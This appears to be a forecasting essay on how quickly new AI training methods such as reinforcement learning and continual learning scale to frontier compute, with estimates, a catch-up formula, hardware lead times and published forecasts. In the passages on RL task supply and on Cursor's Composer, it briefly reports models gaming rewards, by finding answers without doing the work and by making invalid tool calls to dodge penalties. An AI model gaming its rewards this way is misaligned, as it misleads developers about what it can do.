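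Cursor's ratio of post-training to pretraining compute doesn't show that RL had reached the frontier, because the ratio depends on the size of the base model. Cursor didn't name the base model in its announcement. If that model took as much compute to train as DeepSeek-V3, an equal amount of post-training would be only about 1% of what xAI's slide implies for Grok 4. A forecaster needs to know both the share of a run's compute that goes to RL and the absolute amount.

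In May 2026, Cursor announced that it was training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times as much total compute. This fits the last part of Epoch AI's forecast, because once RL makes up more than half of a run, another tenfold increase in RL compute requires more total compute.

We can roughly estimate the compute used in an RL run for Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1, released in June 2026, with the method Epoch AI used for Phi-4-reasoning. Microsoft AI trained a model that uses 35 billion parameters per token on at most 12,000 answers per step, over thousands of steps. If we guess that a run lasted 5,000 steps and an average answer had 20,000 tokens, the run took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, or 5% of pretraining compute. Doubling both guesses gives about 20%. So a year after Grok 4, Microsoft's largest RL run for this model probably still used well under half as much compute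 as pretraining.

Microsoft AI and DeepSeek also train in a way that makes RL harder to count. Each developer first uses RL to build several specialist models for subjects such as mathematics and programming, then trains one model to imitate the specialists' answers, and finally applies more RL to that model. Counting only the last stage would miss most of the RL that produced the final model's abilities. The fairest total includes the RL used to train the specialists, but a developer's stated share may leave it out.

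Reports about the leading companies mostly confirm the direction of change in RL compute. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, January 2026) reported that major gains were coming from more RL compute and that the companies were concentrating on scaling it. This suggests that RL compute was still growing, but doesn't show whether it was growing fourfold or a hundredfold a year.

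As of mid-2026, Grok 4 was still the largest training run known to Epoch AI. If total compute had kept growing fivefold a year from Grok 4, the largest run by then would have used about 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP. Public data isn't enough to determine whether companies had trained such models without giving enough detail for an estimate, or growth had slowed. Rising scores aren't enough either, because Epoch AI thinks RL has probably become considerably more efficient since o1 and o3. If so, models could improve steadily even if compute grew more slowly.

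### The interval under each test

| Test for a scaled system | When RL passed it | Time since o1-preview |
|---|---|---|
| Compute comparable to the largest runs | July 2025, with Grok 4 | 10 months |
| Growth limited by hardware | Unknown, but Epoch AI's two forecasts suggest some time in 2026 | About 16 months to a little over 2 years |
| Hardware built for the method | No clear date | – |
| Wide commercial use | Between September 2024 and January 2025 | 0 to 4 months |

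Commercial use was the last stage of scaling for pretraining but the first for RL. ChatGPT appeared two and a half years after GPT-3, but OpenAI offered o1-preview to ChatGPT subscribers on the day it published the charts, because it already had a popular product to add a better model to. R1 reached a much wider public four months later, and its low reported cost helped set off a sell-off in technology shares. A forecaster who dates scaling by a method's first popular product could therefore be years late for pretraining and almost a year early for RL.

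The hardware test gives no useful date because RL runs on the same chips as pretraining. xAI used an existing cluster, and says that changes to its software and algorithms made training six times more efficient. Companies may since have designed clusters with RL in mind, but scaling RL didn't require them.

The ten-month figure depends almost entirely on information from xAI, which had an obvious interest in presenting the run as unprecedented. The evidence is xAI's slide, its written announcement and an estimate by Epoch AI that also traces back to the company. Without Grok 4, the earliest public claim of RL on the scale of pretraining would be Cursor's, about 17 months after o1-preview and probably for a much smaller model. A forecaster who discounted xAI's account completely would have to rely on Epoch AI's projections, which put RL at the frontier between early 2026 and somewhat after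 the end of that year.

Ten months to about two years seems a reasonable range for how long RL took to scale, and the lower half seems more likely. xAI's claim is specific enough that a large error would embarrass the company, and even the least favourable reading of the slide implies an RL stage larger than GPT-4's whole training run. But the upper end is longer than pretraining took to get from GPT-2 to GPT-3, so we can't be confident that RL scaled faster than pretraining after a convincing early result.

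## What sets the length of the interval

RL took between ten months and about two years to scale, and pretraining took 15 months to get from GPT-2 to GPT-3. Two cases are too few to reliably predict the next method's interval from their average, so a forecaster also needs to know what developers do during the interval. Developers have to find compute (and sometimes build hardware), make tasks or collect data, write training software, and run experiments until they have a stable recipe.

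| Part of the interval | What RL needed | What would make it longer for another method |
|---|---|---|
| Moving compute | Chips that companies already used for pretraining and for serving customers | Starting further below the frontier, or companies that hesitate to commit chips |
| Building hardware | Almost nothing new | Poor performance on existing chips |
| Making tasks and data | Maths and coding problems, and later copies of websites and office software | Tasks that take days to attempt, or that nobody can check cheaply |
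| Writing software | Systems that both write answers and update the model | A design that current software doesn't support |
| Finding a stable recipe | Repeated runs to find settings that didn't break down | Test runs that each take months |

Developers can do much of this work in parallel, so adding up the times for all five parts would overstate the interval. A company can order chips while contractors write tasks, and the two jobs together take only as long as the slower one. Experiments overlap less, because a developer usually wants a stable run at one size before paying for one ten times larger.

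### The arithmetic of catching up

Suppose the largest run of a new method uses a thousandth of the compute of the largest training runs, and developers increase it tenfold every four months, roughly the pace from o1 to o3. Three tenfold increases take 12 months. But other training runs grow during those months too, so the method will still be behind. With a frontier that grows fourfold a year, the rate Epoch AI assumed in its 2025 forecast, the time to parity is

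months to parity = 12 × log G / (log m − log f)

The method reaches parity with the frontier in 12 × log G / (log m − log f) months, where G is the gap in compute at the start, m is the factor by which the method's compute grows each year, and f is the same factor for the frontier. Compute that grows tenfold every four months grows 1,000-fold a year. If the gap is also 1,000-fold and the frontier grows about fourfold a year, then in base 10 log G and log m are both 3 and log f is 0.6, so parity takes 12 × 3/2.4, or 15 months.

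| Time the method takes to grow tenfold | Months to parity from a 100-fold gap | From a 1,000-fold gap | From a 10,000-fold gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 7 | 11 | 14 |
| 4 months | 10 | 15 | 20 |
| 5 months | 13 | 20 | 27 |
| 12 months | 60 | 90 | 121 |

The interval depends heavily on the method's growth rate, as the last row shows. A method that grows tenfold a year gains slowly on the frontier and takes seven and a half years to close a 1,000-fold gap. Anything that slows each step, such as a shortage of tasks or a recipe that keeps breaking down, can therefore lengthen the interval far more than a larger starting gap would. The frontier's growth rate matters less. If the frontier grows fivefold a year instead of fourfold, the 15-month interval becomes 16 months.

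Once the method catches up with the frontier, it can grow only as fast as the frontier does, so the next tenfold increase takes about 20 months, five times as long as each earlier one.

Pretraining provides a rough check on the formula. GPT-2 used about 100 times as much compute as GPT-1 had eight months earlier, which is also tenfold every four months. GPT-1 had used about 1/480 of the compute of the largest run before it. The formula predicts that this gap would close after 13 months, in July 2019. Nvidia's Megatron-LM became the largest known run in September 2019. The compute estimates are too rough for such close agreement to mean much, but they suggest that RL's early growth was not unusually fast.

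Companies can find the compute for a new method in several places. Denain and Wu found that final training runs take only a minority of Chinese developers' research compute, so a company can redirect chips from experiments as well as from its main run. RL can also use chips that pretraining can't easily use. Patel and AJ (2025), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning*, explain that the chips generating answers don't need to be in the same building as the chips updating the model. A company has to own enough chips to serve customers at the busiest hour, and at least one developer was using the idle ones at other times to generate training data at almost no extra cost. A method that needs one large synchronized cluster would have fewer chips available.

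### How long hardware takes

A developer can rent chips for a small run within days. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates how the wait for hardware grows with the size of the investment.

| What the developer needs | Investment | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Its own chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
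| A new data centre | About $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| A very large data centre or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| A major upgrade to a chip factory | About $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new leading-edge chip factory | About $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

Rented chips are enough for training runs of around 10^24 FLOP. Demonstrating a method at a thousandth of Grok 4's training compute takes about half that, so even a small company could do it without building anything. A large company could then scale the method to the frontier on clusters it already owns. It would need new construction only to go beyond the frontier, or if the method ran badly on existing chips.

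In one essay, Epoch AI estimates that each tenfold increase in a company's compute adds about a year to the wait, but elsewhere in the essay it uses eight months. Its central estimate is that a trillion-dollar cluster would arrive around 2035, rather than around 2030 as the 2025 trend implied. The 20 months for a tenfold increase after parity may therefore be too short in later years. The largest sites show no slowdown so far. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, a rate of tenfold every 23 months.

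Vladimir Nesov, who writes about training compute on LessWrong, estimates that it takes one to two years for a decision to build a training system to lead to visible progress in AI models. His best example is the GB200 NVL72, an Nvidia rack that joins 72 chips so closely that they can share their memory. It came out in 2024, but companies didn't have it at gigawatt scale until 2026. Nesov attributes the delay to limited factory capacity and labour. Suppliers take many months to make the chips, racks and cooling equipment, and builders need time to assemble and test them. The first fifth of a new generation is therefore ready well before most of the rest, which helps a new method because its early runs need only a fraction of the hardware.

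Epoch AI's satellite and permit data support Nesov's date for the racks. OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, uses Nvidia chips of this generation. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) reports that construction began in the second quarter of 2024. Two of the eight buildings were probably running by September 2025. At the end of November 2026, Epoch AI's *Data centers* listed 824 megawatts for computing equipment, or roughly 1.1 gigawatts including cooling and other overheads. The first buildings therefore took less than a year and a half, and the first gigawatt took about two and a half years.

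That makes Nesov's one to two years reasonable for the first part of a large site but optimistic for the whole. Across the sites in Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), the time from the start of construction to one gigawatt ranged from 1 to 3.6 years, partly based on projections. Epoch AI counts from when builders begin clearing land until enough power is available, so these times exclude planning and training. It expects five other Stargate sites, where work began between mid-2025 and early 2026, to be completed in late 2028, after about three years.

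Schedules also slip. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) gives typical building times of 12 to 18 months but describes growing obstacles, including opposition from communities worried about power prices. In April 2026, Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) moved the expected opening of Abilene's last two buildings from July to November. Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* (2026) reports that two other buildings there, due in March, were still not online in June. Amazon's site for Anthropic in Indiana, started at about the same time as Abilene, passed one gigawatt in March 2026. Two companies that started building at about the same time could thus be more than half a year apart.

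### The supply of tasks for RL

Pretraining could start from text that people had already written, but RL needs tasks, each with a prompt and a grader that scores the result. It often also needs an environment for the model to act in. For example, a developer might copy a travel website, ask the model to find the cheapest two-bedroom flat for certain dates, and have a program check the answer.

Tasks also stop being useful for RL once the model succeeds on every attempt. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI companies and at startups that sell environments. Several wanted the model to succeed on at least 2 or 3% of attempts, or at least once in 64 or 128 attempts. One suggested dropping a task once the model succeeded about 70% of the time. Companies therefore have to keep replacing easy tasks with harder ones as the model improves.

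The interviewees mostly put the price of a task at $200 to $2,000, and that of rare, complex programming tasks at $20,000. A simple copy of a website costs about $20,000, and a good copy of a product such as Slack can cost $300,000, but one copy can support hundreds of tasks. Kourabi and Patel report that OpenAI bought hundreds of website copies to train its ChatGPT Agent. At $20,000 each, these would cost several million dollars.

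Running a task in training can cost more than making it. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* assumes that the model makes 64 attempts each time a developer uses a task in a run, and that each attempt takes 500,000 tokens at $15 per million. Each use then costs $480, and five uses across research and production cost $2,400. Mechanize sells such tasks and uses the estimate to argue that developers should pay more for them. The token price looks closer to what customers pay than to what a developer spends on its own chips, so the true cost is probably lower.

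These figures give a rough idea of how many tasks a very large run needs. If xAI spent $245 million on RL for Grok 4, half the estimated total cost, that would pay for one pass through about 500,000 tasks at $480 each. Making that many tasks would cost between $100 million and $1 billion. But Tan and colleagues found that models could repeat maths problems 25 times without visible harm. If the same is true of longer tasks, 20,000 would be enough, and making them would cost between $4 million and $40 million. The range is wide because nobody has published how many times frontier models can repeat such tasks without harm.

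Keeping quality high while making many tasks is probably a bigger limit than money. Barber and Denain cite a report that Anthropic discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in a year, and a projection that OpenAI would spend about $19 billion on research compute in 2026. Quality is hard to maintain because models often find ways to earn the reward without doing the work, for instance by looking up a later version of the code that already contains the fix, and closing such loopholes takes many rounds of testing. One founder said that finding experts was fairly easy but managing them and checking their work was hard.

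Public information is much better on prices than on speed. Kourabi and Patel counted more than 35 companies selling environments by January 2026, 16 months after o1, so the supply had grown quickly. But a founder told Barber and Denain that the company could have earned more if it could have made good tasks faster. Both are consistent with the supply of tasks slowing RL but not stopping it.

Some seemingly large results have needed surprisingly few tasks. Alibaba used fewer than 4,000 question-and-answer pairs in one stage of RL for its Qwen model. Patel and AJ caution that choosing so few questions takes a lot of work, because they had to be new to the model, varied, and as hard as possible without being beyond it. Finding them means first running the model on many others. For subjects without a single right answer, developers can have another model grade the work against written criteria.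 OpenAI collected such criteria from more than 260 physicians for a medical test. This method lets developers use tasks from many more subjects, but experts have to write the criteria and the grader can be wrong.

A method that learned from ordinary use, or from existing text and video, would need few purpose-built tasks and so might avoid this part of the interval. A forecaster should therefore find out what a new method learns from before assuming that it will need as many purpose-built tasks as RL did.

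### Software and stable recipes

Pretraining software mainly has to process text efficiently on one cluster. RL software also has to write answers quickly, run them in environments, grade them, and send the updated model back to the chips that write the answers. Patel and AJ note that most environments run on ordinary processors in separate machines, which have to respond quickly and recover from crashes without ruining a run. They say RL takes much larger engineering teams to set up than pretraining. RL also led OpenAI to merge the team that ran models for research with the team that ran them for customers, and led Anthropic and Google to make similar changes.

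The RL examples suggest that this work takes an experienced team months. DeepSeek released R1 four months after o1-preview, and xAI released Grok 4 about five months after Grok 3. Both companies already had strong base models and engineers who knew how to run large clusters. They would have less of a head start on a method that also required a new kind of base model.

The time spent on experiments is the hardest part of the interval to estimate, because a developer can't know in advance how many will fail. Khatri et al. and Microsoft AI both found that a recipe can look stable in short tests and break down later.

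Long tasks create a delay that extra chips can't easily remove. Suppose an agent takes eight hours to finish a task, and the developer waits for the results before each update. A thousand updates would take 8,000 hours, or 11 months, however many agents work at once. Developers can start new attempts before the old ones finish, but the model then learns from an older version's answers. They can also make fewer, larger updates. Patel and AJ expect the problem to be worst in subjects such as biology and chip manufacturing, where physical experiments limit the speed of the work. A method for teaching models to do week-long work could take much longer to scale than RL on mathematics did, even with the same compute.

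### The case for fast scaling

In May 2026, Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, gave the best-known argument for a short interval. He argued that companies already have the computing power that was not yet available when the transformer was introduced, so a new method could use it from the start. He also expects companies to have many proposals for new methods ready. If language models stopped improving with scale, he thinks there would be a few months of confusion while companies tried these proposals, and then progress would continue from where it had stopped.

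Alexander separates this interval from the wait for the invention itself. For the invention, he uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted t years will last about t more. The chance that it lasts at least another x years is t/(t + x). The transformer was nine years old in 2026, so the chance that nothing equally important appears within three years is 9/12, or 75%, which leaves a 25% chance of a successor by 2029. For an advance as large as deep learning itself, which he dates to 16 years before 2026, there is a 25% chance within about five years. If scaling takes another one or two years, the 2029 date becomes 2030 or 2031. These numbers are a starting point at best because the rule uses only one fact about the past, although Alexander thinks the growing number of AI researchers makes them too cautious.

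RL supports his argument about compute better than pretraining does. xAI scaled RL on an existing cluster less than a year after OpenAI published its charts. When the transformer appeared in June 2017, another system had already used about 900 times as much compute, so researchers could in principle have trained a much larger transformer immediately. Reaching the frontier with GPT-3 still took 35 months. Hardware mostly held scaling to a slower pace only in the next 30 months, up to ChatGPT. Today's data centres would shorten those 30 months, but the earlier 35 went largely on learning what to build and becoming confident enough to pay for it.

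Companies should need less persuading now, because they have seen two methods repay a large investment. But Alexander's argument applies only to a company "willing to bet" on the new method, and he expects leading companies to avoid that risk while language models keep improving. A method demonstrated in 2027 could therefore wait for years, as DeepMind's Gato did when Google moved its researchers to Gemini. In that case, the delay would depend on how well the existing method was doing.

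Existing chips may also suit a new method badly. Companies choose their hardware for transformers, and even RL uses it much less efficiently than pretraining does. Under the catch-up formula, a method that gets only a tenth as much useful work from each chip has a gap ten times larger, which adds about five months at RL's early pace. Once the method reaches the frontier, making up the same factor takes about 20 months. Redesigned hardware could remove the inefficiency, but Nesov's example suggests that installing it at gigawatt scale would take about two years after it first became available.

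Software can sometimes make up for unsuitable hardware. Very large models run best on chips that share a lot of fast memory, and Nesov estimates that Nvidia's older eight-chip servers have 0.6 to 1.4 terabytes of it, compared with 14 to 20 in the newer racks. DeepSeek still served its V3 model efficiently on older hardware by spreading it across at least 320 chips in 40 servers. A method therefore may not have to wait for ideal machines.

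Another reply to Alexander is that the first working version of a method is usually poor. It tends to need far more compute than later versions for the same result, and it may do only a few things better than existing systems. A company with plenty of chips can train that version immediately, but improving it takes experiments, and researchers can run only so many at a time.

### Byrnes's case for an almost immediate jump

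Some researchers expect a method that would avoid most of these delays. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Steven Byrnes (2025) argues that language models will never become superintelligent, meaning much better and faster than humans at working things out in essentially every field. He expects superintelligence to come from an algorithm more like the human brain's. Once that algorithm does anything impressive, he thinks reaching superintelligence will take between zero and 30 person-years of research and at most two years of calendar time, and that it could even happen within a single training run.

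Byrnes's argument starts from the human cortex, the outer layer of the brain, which he describes as a fairly uniform learning algorithm repeated about 100 million times. Human brains invented farming, science and computers without being redesigned for each. He infers that intelligence has a fairly simple core that researchers haven't found, and that a machine with this core could learn new kinds of work on its own.

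For such a method, nearly every part of the interval would be short. Byrnes guesses that training it to human level would take one gaming chip, or less than a thousandth of the compute that went into language models in 2022. A thousandth of GPT-4's compute is about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, which would take one H100 roughly 19,000 hours at 30% of its peak speed, costing about $40,000 at $2 an hour. No company would have to build hardware or move chips away from other work. The method would direct its own learning, so nobody would need to make thousands of tasks for it. Byrnes expects researchers to speed up training early on, until a full run takes a couple of weeks.

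Byrnes also explains why progress would be so sudden. Language models learn mainly by imitating human text, which gives them useful abilities early but helps less near the limits of human knowledge. A brain-like method would have to learn from scratch, as the game-playing program AlphaZero did. Most of the research would come before the method could do anything language models couldn't, so little would be left to do by the time outsiders noticed it. Byrnes challenges anyone who expects slow progress to name the ingredient that would still be holding the method back at that point, and says he can't see one.

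His two years therefore start much later than the interval for pretraining or RL, and leave out years of obscure work that might include several proofs of concept. The compute test would also fail to detect such a system, because the system might become superintelligent without ever using as much compute as the largest training runs.

Critics discussing the essay answered the challenge by naming efficiency as the ingredient. They argued that the first version might need a thousand times as much compute as a human brain uses in a lifetime of learning, and that researchers would need time to close that gap. Meanwhile, developers would run the method on large clusters, probably combined with language models, and people would notice its effects more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming chip. One critic gave only about a 3% chance that a small team with very little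 compute would go from an unimpressive system to superintelligence in under two weeks.

The critics also doubted that a simple idea takes little work to develop. Someone could explain the core of a modern language model in about 30 pages, yet making such models good took years of research. Evolution built the brain in small steps that each had to be useful, so the brain's algorithm may combine about 20 separate innovations, and a system with only some of them might be useful but limited. Byrnes replied that a partly finished system would still be worse than a language model, so nobody would find it impressive. In a July 2026 note, he added that language models improved through a long series of advances because they rely on data and compute, which a brain-like method wouldn't do.

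AlphaZero supports Byrnes's view less than it seems to. One critic estimated from its predecessor's training that going from skilled human play to clearly superhuman play takes 30 to 300 times as much compute. Any large company could supply that increase in a day for a method that runs on a single chip, but if the method first becomes impressive at frontier scale, the increase would take two and a half to four years with compute growing fourfold a year. The disagreement therefore depends mostly on how much compute the first impressive version needs, and Byrnes's low figure is a guess based on his view of what the brain computes.

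Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs are rare in technologies with so much money at stake, but he offers a few examples, such as Bitcoin and wheels on suitcases. He compares the search for the core of intelligence to work on the Riemann hypothesis in mathematics, because a proof can be very hard to find and still be simple. He expects language models to help with the search only as ordinary research tools. If the models can do more of the research themselves, they might find a new method sooner or shorten the experiments needed to improve it.

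Evidence from past methods supports Byrnes's critics, since transformers and RL both improved over several visible steps and gained a great deal from large clusters. But both depended on models that had learned from human text, and Byrnes expects the next method to work without such models.

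## A worked forecast for continual learning

Continual learning means that a model keeps learning from its work after release. Most language models don't do this because developers freeze their weights, or parameters, before release, so a model corrected on Monday can repeat its mistake on Tuesday. On 27 October 2026, Google Research's *The sleep framework* still described deployed models as "largely static".

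Companies want continual learning and researchers have working prototypes, but there is no public curve relating its benefits to compute over a wide range. This makes it a good test case for the whole procedure.

### Changing weights and keeping notes

*Continual Learning Exam* (2026), which introduces a benchmark of the same name, defines the method with one formula:

(θ′, s′) = U(θ, s, e)

θ stands for the model's weights, s for everything the system retains outside them, and e for new experience. U is the rule that turns these into updated weights θ′ and an updated store s′. A coding agent that writes down how to run a company's tests, and reads the note next week, changes only s. Keeping months of conversation in a long context also leaves θ alone.

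Notes are already widely used, for example in ChatGPT's memory feature. Changing the weights is harder because of catastrophic forgetting, in which learning something new destroys older knowledge. Researchers described the problem in 1989. *Teaching AI to learn*, a January 2026 news article in Transformer, mentions some evidence that larger language models forget more.

Notes also have weaknesses. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compared several methods on a sequence of tasks. Methods that only rewrite the prompt adapted quickly to each new stage but did worse on later ones. RL on the weights handled changed facts best, although noisy rewards could mislead it. *CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026) also found that weight updates transferred better to later tasks and caused less forgetting than in-context learning, but it tested this on only one adversarial task.

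The forecast below is about changing the weights, since that is the version not yet known to be scaled.

### Step 1: classify the evidence

*Continual Learning Exam* tests how well frontier models do with notes alone. More than 50 professionals wrote its 120 tasks, each with five levels, which are successive assignments in the same job. An agent must pass one level to unlock the next. The best system, Anthropic's Claude Code with Opus 5, passed 47.7% of the 600 levels and finished all five in 23.3% of tasks.

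That result understates how often the system passed a level it reached, because an agent that fails the first level also misses the four after it. Suppose an agent passes each level it reaches with probability p. It finishes all five with probability p^5, so a 23.3% completion rate implies that p is about 0.75. It would then pass (p + p² + p³ + p⁴ + p⁵)/5, or 45%, of all levels, which is close to the actual score. The best system therefore probably passed about three-quarters of the levels it reached.

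Neither figure isolates learning, which would require running the same agent with its notes erased. Feedback and a second submission raised completion by a median of 5.3 percentage points, but part of that gain may come from trying again. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (2026) reports that retained experience helped agents avoid repeating old searches but also made them more likely to skip checks that the new task needed.

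The best public example of changing weights in a live product is Tab, Cursor's code-completion model. By October 2025, Cursor was updating Tab from users' decisions to accept or reject suggestions. Each round of deployment and data collection took 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them 28% more often. According to RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025), Tab handled more than 400 million requests a day.

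Cursor then applied the approach to its coding agent, Composer. Daily Dose of Data Science dates the project to March 2026. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a cycle of about five hours in which Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' sessions, converts users' reactions into rewards, adjusts all the weights, tests the new version and releases it. In a controlled comparison, the share of Composer's edits that users kept rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

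These gains are real but small. Composer also learned to exploit its rewards. Cursor at first discarded examples with invalid tool calls, so the model learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Every user gets the same updated model, which learns from programmers in general rather than spending six months learning one employer's preferences.

Research prototypes address forgetting more directly, but at smaller scale. *Introducing Nested Learning* (Behrouz and Mirrokni, 2025) proposed dividing a model into parts that update at different speeds. Its model, HOPE, had at most 1.3 billion parameters. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that the approach was "probably just making the model forget a little bit less".

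*Language Models Need Sleep* (2026) extends HOPE with two alternating phases. In the wake phase, the model takes in new text and stores it in its faster parts. In the sleep phase, it takes in almost nothing new while the procedure adds a few parameters to a slower part and trains only those, so that the changed model can still do what the old one could. The procedure then clears the temporary storage. On Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters, this method classified text better than earlier methods as new categories arrived. More rounds of consolidation helped with long documents, but that comparison varies the design rather than the amount of compute.

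*The Art of Not Forgetting A Local Learning Architecture for Continual Learning* (2026) is one of the few direct tests of scale, but it compared very small models, with 6.4 million and 29.8 million parameters. The larger model was barely better when training data was limited, but scored about 6% better on a measure of forgetting with 25 times as much data. These results can't establish a scaling curve because they cover only two model sizes, less than a factor of 10 apart.

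Research on continued pre-training, a neighbouring field, has got further. *Predictable Scaling Laws of Optimal Hyperparameters for LLM Continued Pre-training* (2026) predicts the best learning rate and batch size for training an existing model on more text. This could help developers avoid failed runs, but it doesn't predict how much a model improves from months of use.

| Evidence | Largest scale | Classification |
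|---|---|---|
| Notes in frontier agents | Frontier models | In wide use, but with weights unchanged |
| Composer | Billions of tokens per update | Proof of concept in a commercial product |
| *Language Models Need Sleep* | 8 billion parameters | Proof of concept |
| HOPE | 1.3 billion parameters | Proof of concept |
| *The Art of Not Forgetting A Local Learning Architecture for Continual Learning* | 29.8 million parameters | Proof of concept with a preliminary scaling test |

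All the weight-based examples fail the range criterion on the checklist for scaling curves, and none includes a prediction that a larger run then confirmed. Cursor comes closest to a scaling demonstration because it plots a training score over successive versions of Composer. To qualify, it would need to relate performance to compute and test whether the model keeps earlier skills after hundreds of updates.

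### Step 2: estimate the compute gap

Cursor hasn't said how much compute its updates use, so most of the inputs are guesses.

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per update | 5 billion | Guess, since Cursor gives only "billions" |
| Parameters used per token | 35 billion | Guess, borrowed from Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1 |
| Operations per parameter and token | 6 | Standard training arithmetic |
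| Updates per year | 1,750 | One every five hours, without a break |
| Largest training run, December 2026 | 5 × 10^27 FLOP | Grok 4's estimate, extended at fivefold growth a year |

One update then takes about 10^21 FLOP, and a year of updates takes about 1.8 × 10^24. The projected frontier is roughly 2,700 times larger. If the frontier hasn't moved since Grok 4, the gap is about 270-fold. If Cursor ran the updates for just a month, the gap to the projected frontier is about 33,000-fold. The gap would be wider if Cursor trains on only some of the tokens it collects.

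HOPE starts from a much smaller scale. If its largest version was trained on 20 tokens per parameter, which is another guess, the training would have taken about 2 × 10^20 FLOP. The projected frontier is 25 million times that.

Learning one person's job would take little compute. In Patel's February 2026 interview, Amodei said that reading a million words would take him days or weeks. If two weeks of work amounts to a million tokens, six months amounts to 13 million. Training a 35-billion-parameter model on those tokens once would take 2.7 × 10^18 FLOP. One H100 running at 30% of its peak speed would finish in about two and a half hours, at a cost of roughly $5. A hundred passes would cost about $500.

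Training a million workers' models once each in this way would use about a two-thousandth of the projected frontier compute. Individual learning could therefore spread widely without passing the compute test. A better test for individual learning is whether, in many different jobs, a frontier model keeps improving over months of work with the same person.

Besides compute, companies need a stable recipe and a way to turn ordinary feedback into rewards. Composer's users usually react within an hour, but Jackson and colleagues expect agents to work for several hours between responses, which will make feedback rarer but clearer. Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?* lists further requirements, including privacy, protection against deliberately harmful data and a way to undo a bad update.

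Testing may be the hardest of these to speed up. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) argues that the main drawback of updating a released model is losing its certification, because the safety reviews and integration tests were done on the old weights. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* makes a similar point about evaluations done once, before release. Cursor's automated tests fit into a five-hour cycle, but a hospital that wants experts to review every new version would have to update far less often.

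### Step 3: estimate the interval

The table uses the catch-up formula to convert these gaps into times, assuming that the frontier grows fivefold a year. It compares RL's early pace, tenfold every four months, with the pace from GPT-2 to GPT-3, almost 60-fold a year.

| Starting point | Gap | Months at RL's pace | Months at the pace from GPT-2 to GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A year of Composer updates, against Grok 4 | 270 | 13 | 27 |
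| A year of Composer updates, against the projected frontier | 2,700 | 18 | 39 |
| A month of Composer updates, against the projected frontier | 33,000 | 24 | 51 |
| HOPE, against the projected frontier | 25 million | 39 | 83 |

RL is the closer precedent for Cursor's method. Both start from a finished model and run on existing chips, and Cursor's users supply the tasks that other developers have to buy. Alexander's argument that companies already own the computing power also applies here. These points favour the shorter times.

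The history of pretraining supports a longer estimate. Researchers published the first scaling law for transformers 31 months after the architecture appeared. Continual learning still resembles that early period, because researchers haven't settled whether to add parameters, replay old data or redesign the network. A redesigned network like HOPE would also need its own pretraining, which RL did not.

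One to three years is a reasonable range for the time from a scaling demonstration to a scaled system, with about 18 months most likely if the method works on existing models. No one has publicly demonstrated scaling for continual learning yet, so the date of the demonstration has to be estimated too. RL took roughly two years to get from the first experiments with rewards for correct answers to the o1 charts. If continual learning takes 24 to 31 months from Tab, in autumn 2025, the demonstration would come between autumn 2027 and spring 2028, and a scaled system between late 2028 and early 2031.

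A cruder check is to assume that continual learning will take as long as pretraining and RL, which each took about three years to go from proof of concept to scaled system. That would give autumn 2028. The best guess from the two calculations together is late 2028 or 2029, though a company with an unpublished scaling curve could be a year or more ahead of this.

These dates assume that the method scales. A one-in-three chance that weight-based continual learning won't reach full scale by 2031 seems plausible, but that figure is a judgement not based on data.

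### Step 4: compare the published forecasts

Forecasters disagree about continual learning partly because they are dating different achievements.

| Forecaster | What the forecast dates | When | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel | Learning on the job as well as a human | 5 to 10 years after early versions, which he expected in 2026 | Progress will be gradual, as it was for in-context learning |
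| Lambert | Systems that seem to adapt rapidly | About 2027 | Better notes and longer contexts will be enough |
| Amodei | A single model that learns on the job | Good chance by early 2027 to early 2028 | Possibly unnecessary, because broad training and long contexts may suffice |

In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel predicted that companies would probably release something in 2026 that they called continual learning. Composer fits this in substance, though Cursor calls its method real-time RL. Patel compared continual learning to learning from examples in a prompt, which GPT-3 did impressively but which still needed years of improvements. Five to ten years from 2026 is 2031 to 2036, so a scaled system in 2029 would be compatible with his forecast.

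Patel's best evidence is that companies spend heavily on environments that teach models skills such as using Excel or a web browser. He argues that they wouldn't spend so much if they expected models to learn these skills on the job. He acknowledges that it can be cheaper to teach a common skill once than to have every copy learn it separately. Amodei replied that Anthropic uses these environments to help models generalise. So heavy spending on environments is only weak evidence that companies are pessimistic about continual learning.

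A reader on the Dwarkesh Podcast site quotes Patel's guess that learning from deployment may follow a power law in the number of copies. The first thousand AI consultants would learn a lot, and the next thousand would add much less. If so, a company with ten times as many users would have less than a tenfold advantage in learning. Cursor could test this by training on different fractions of its traffic.

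Lambert argues in Interconnects that continual learning is "a systems problem rather than a learning problem". He expected AI systems to handle users' information better in 2026 and to seem to adapt rapidly around 2027. He thinks people haven't yet given models all the relevant context of their jobs, so today's poor results may be due more to missing information than to an inability to learn. *Prosaic Continual Learning* similarly predicts that memory and long contexts will become quite useful over 2026 and 2027.

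This forecast is the most likely to come true on time because it requires no new training method. But it may come true without resolving Patel's complaint that no amount of adjusting prompts makes a model improve as an employee would. Results on later tasks partly support him.

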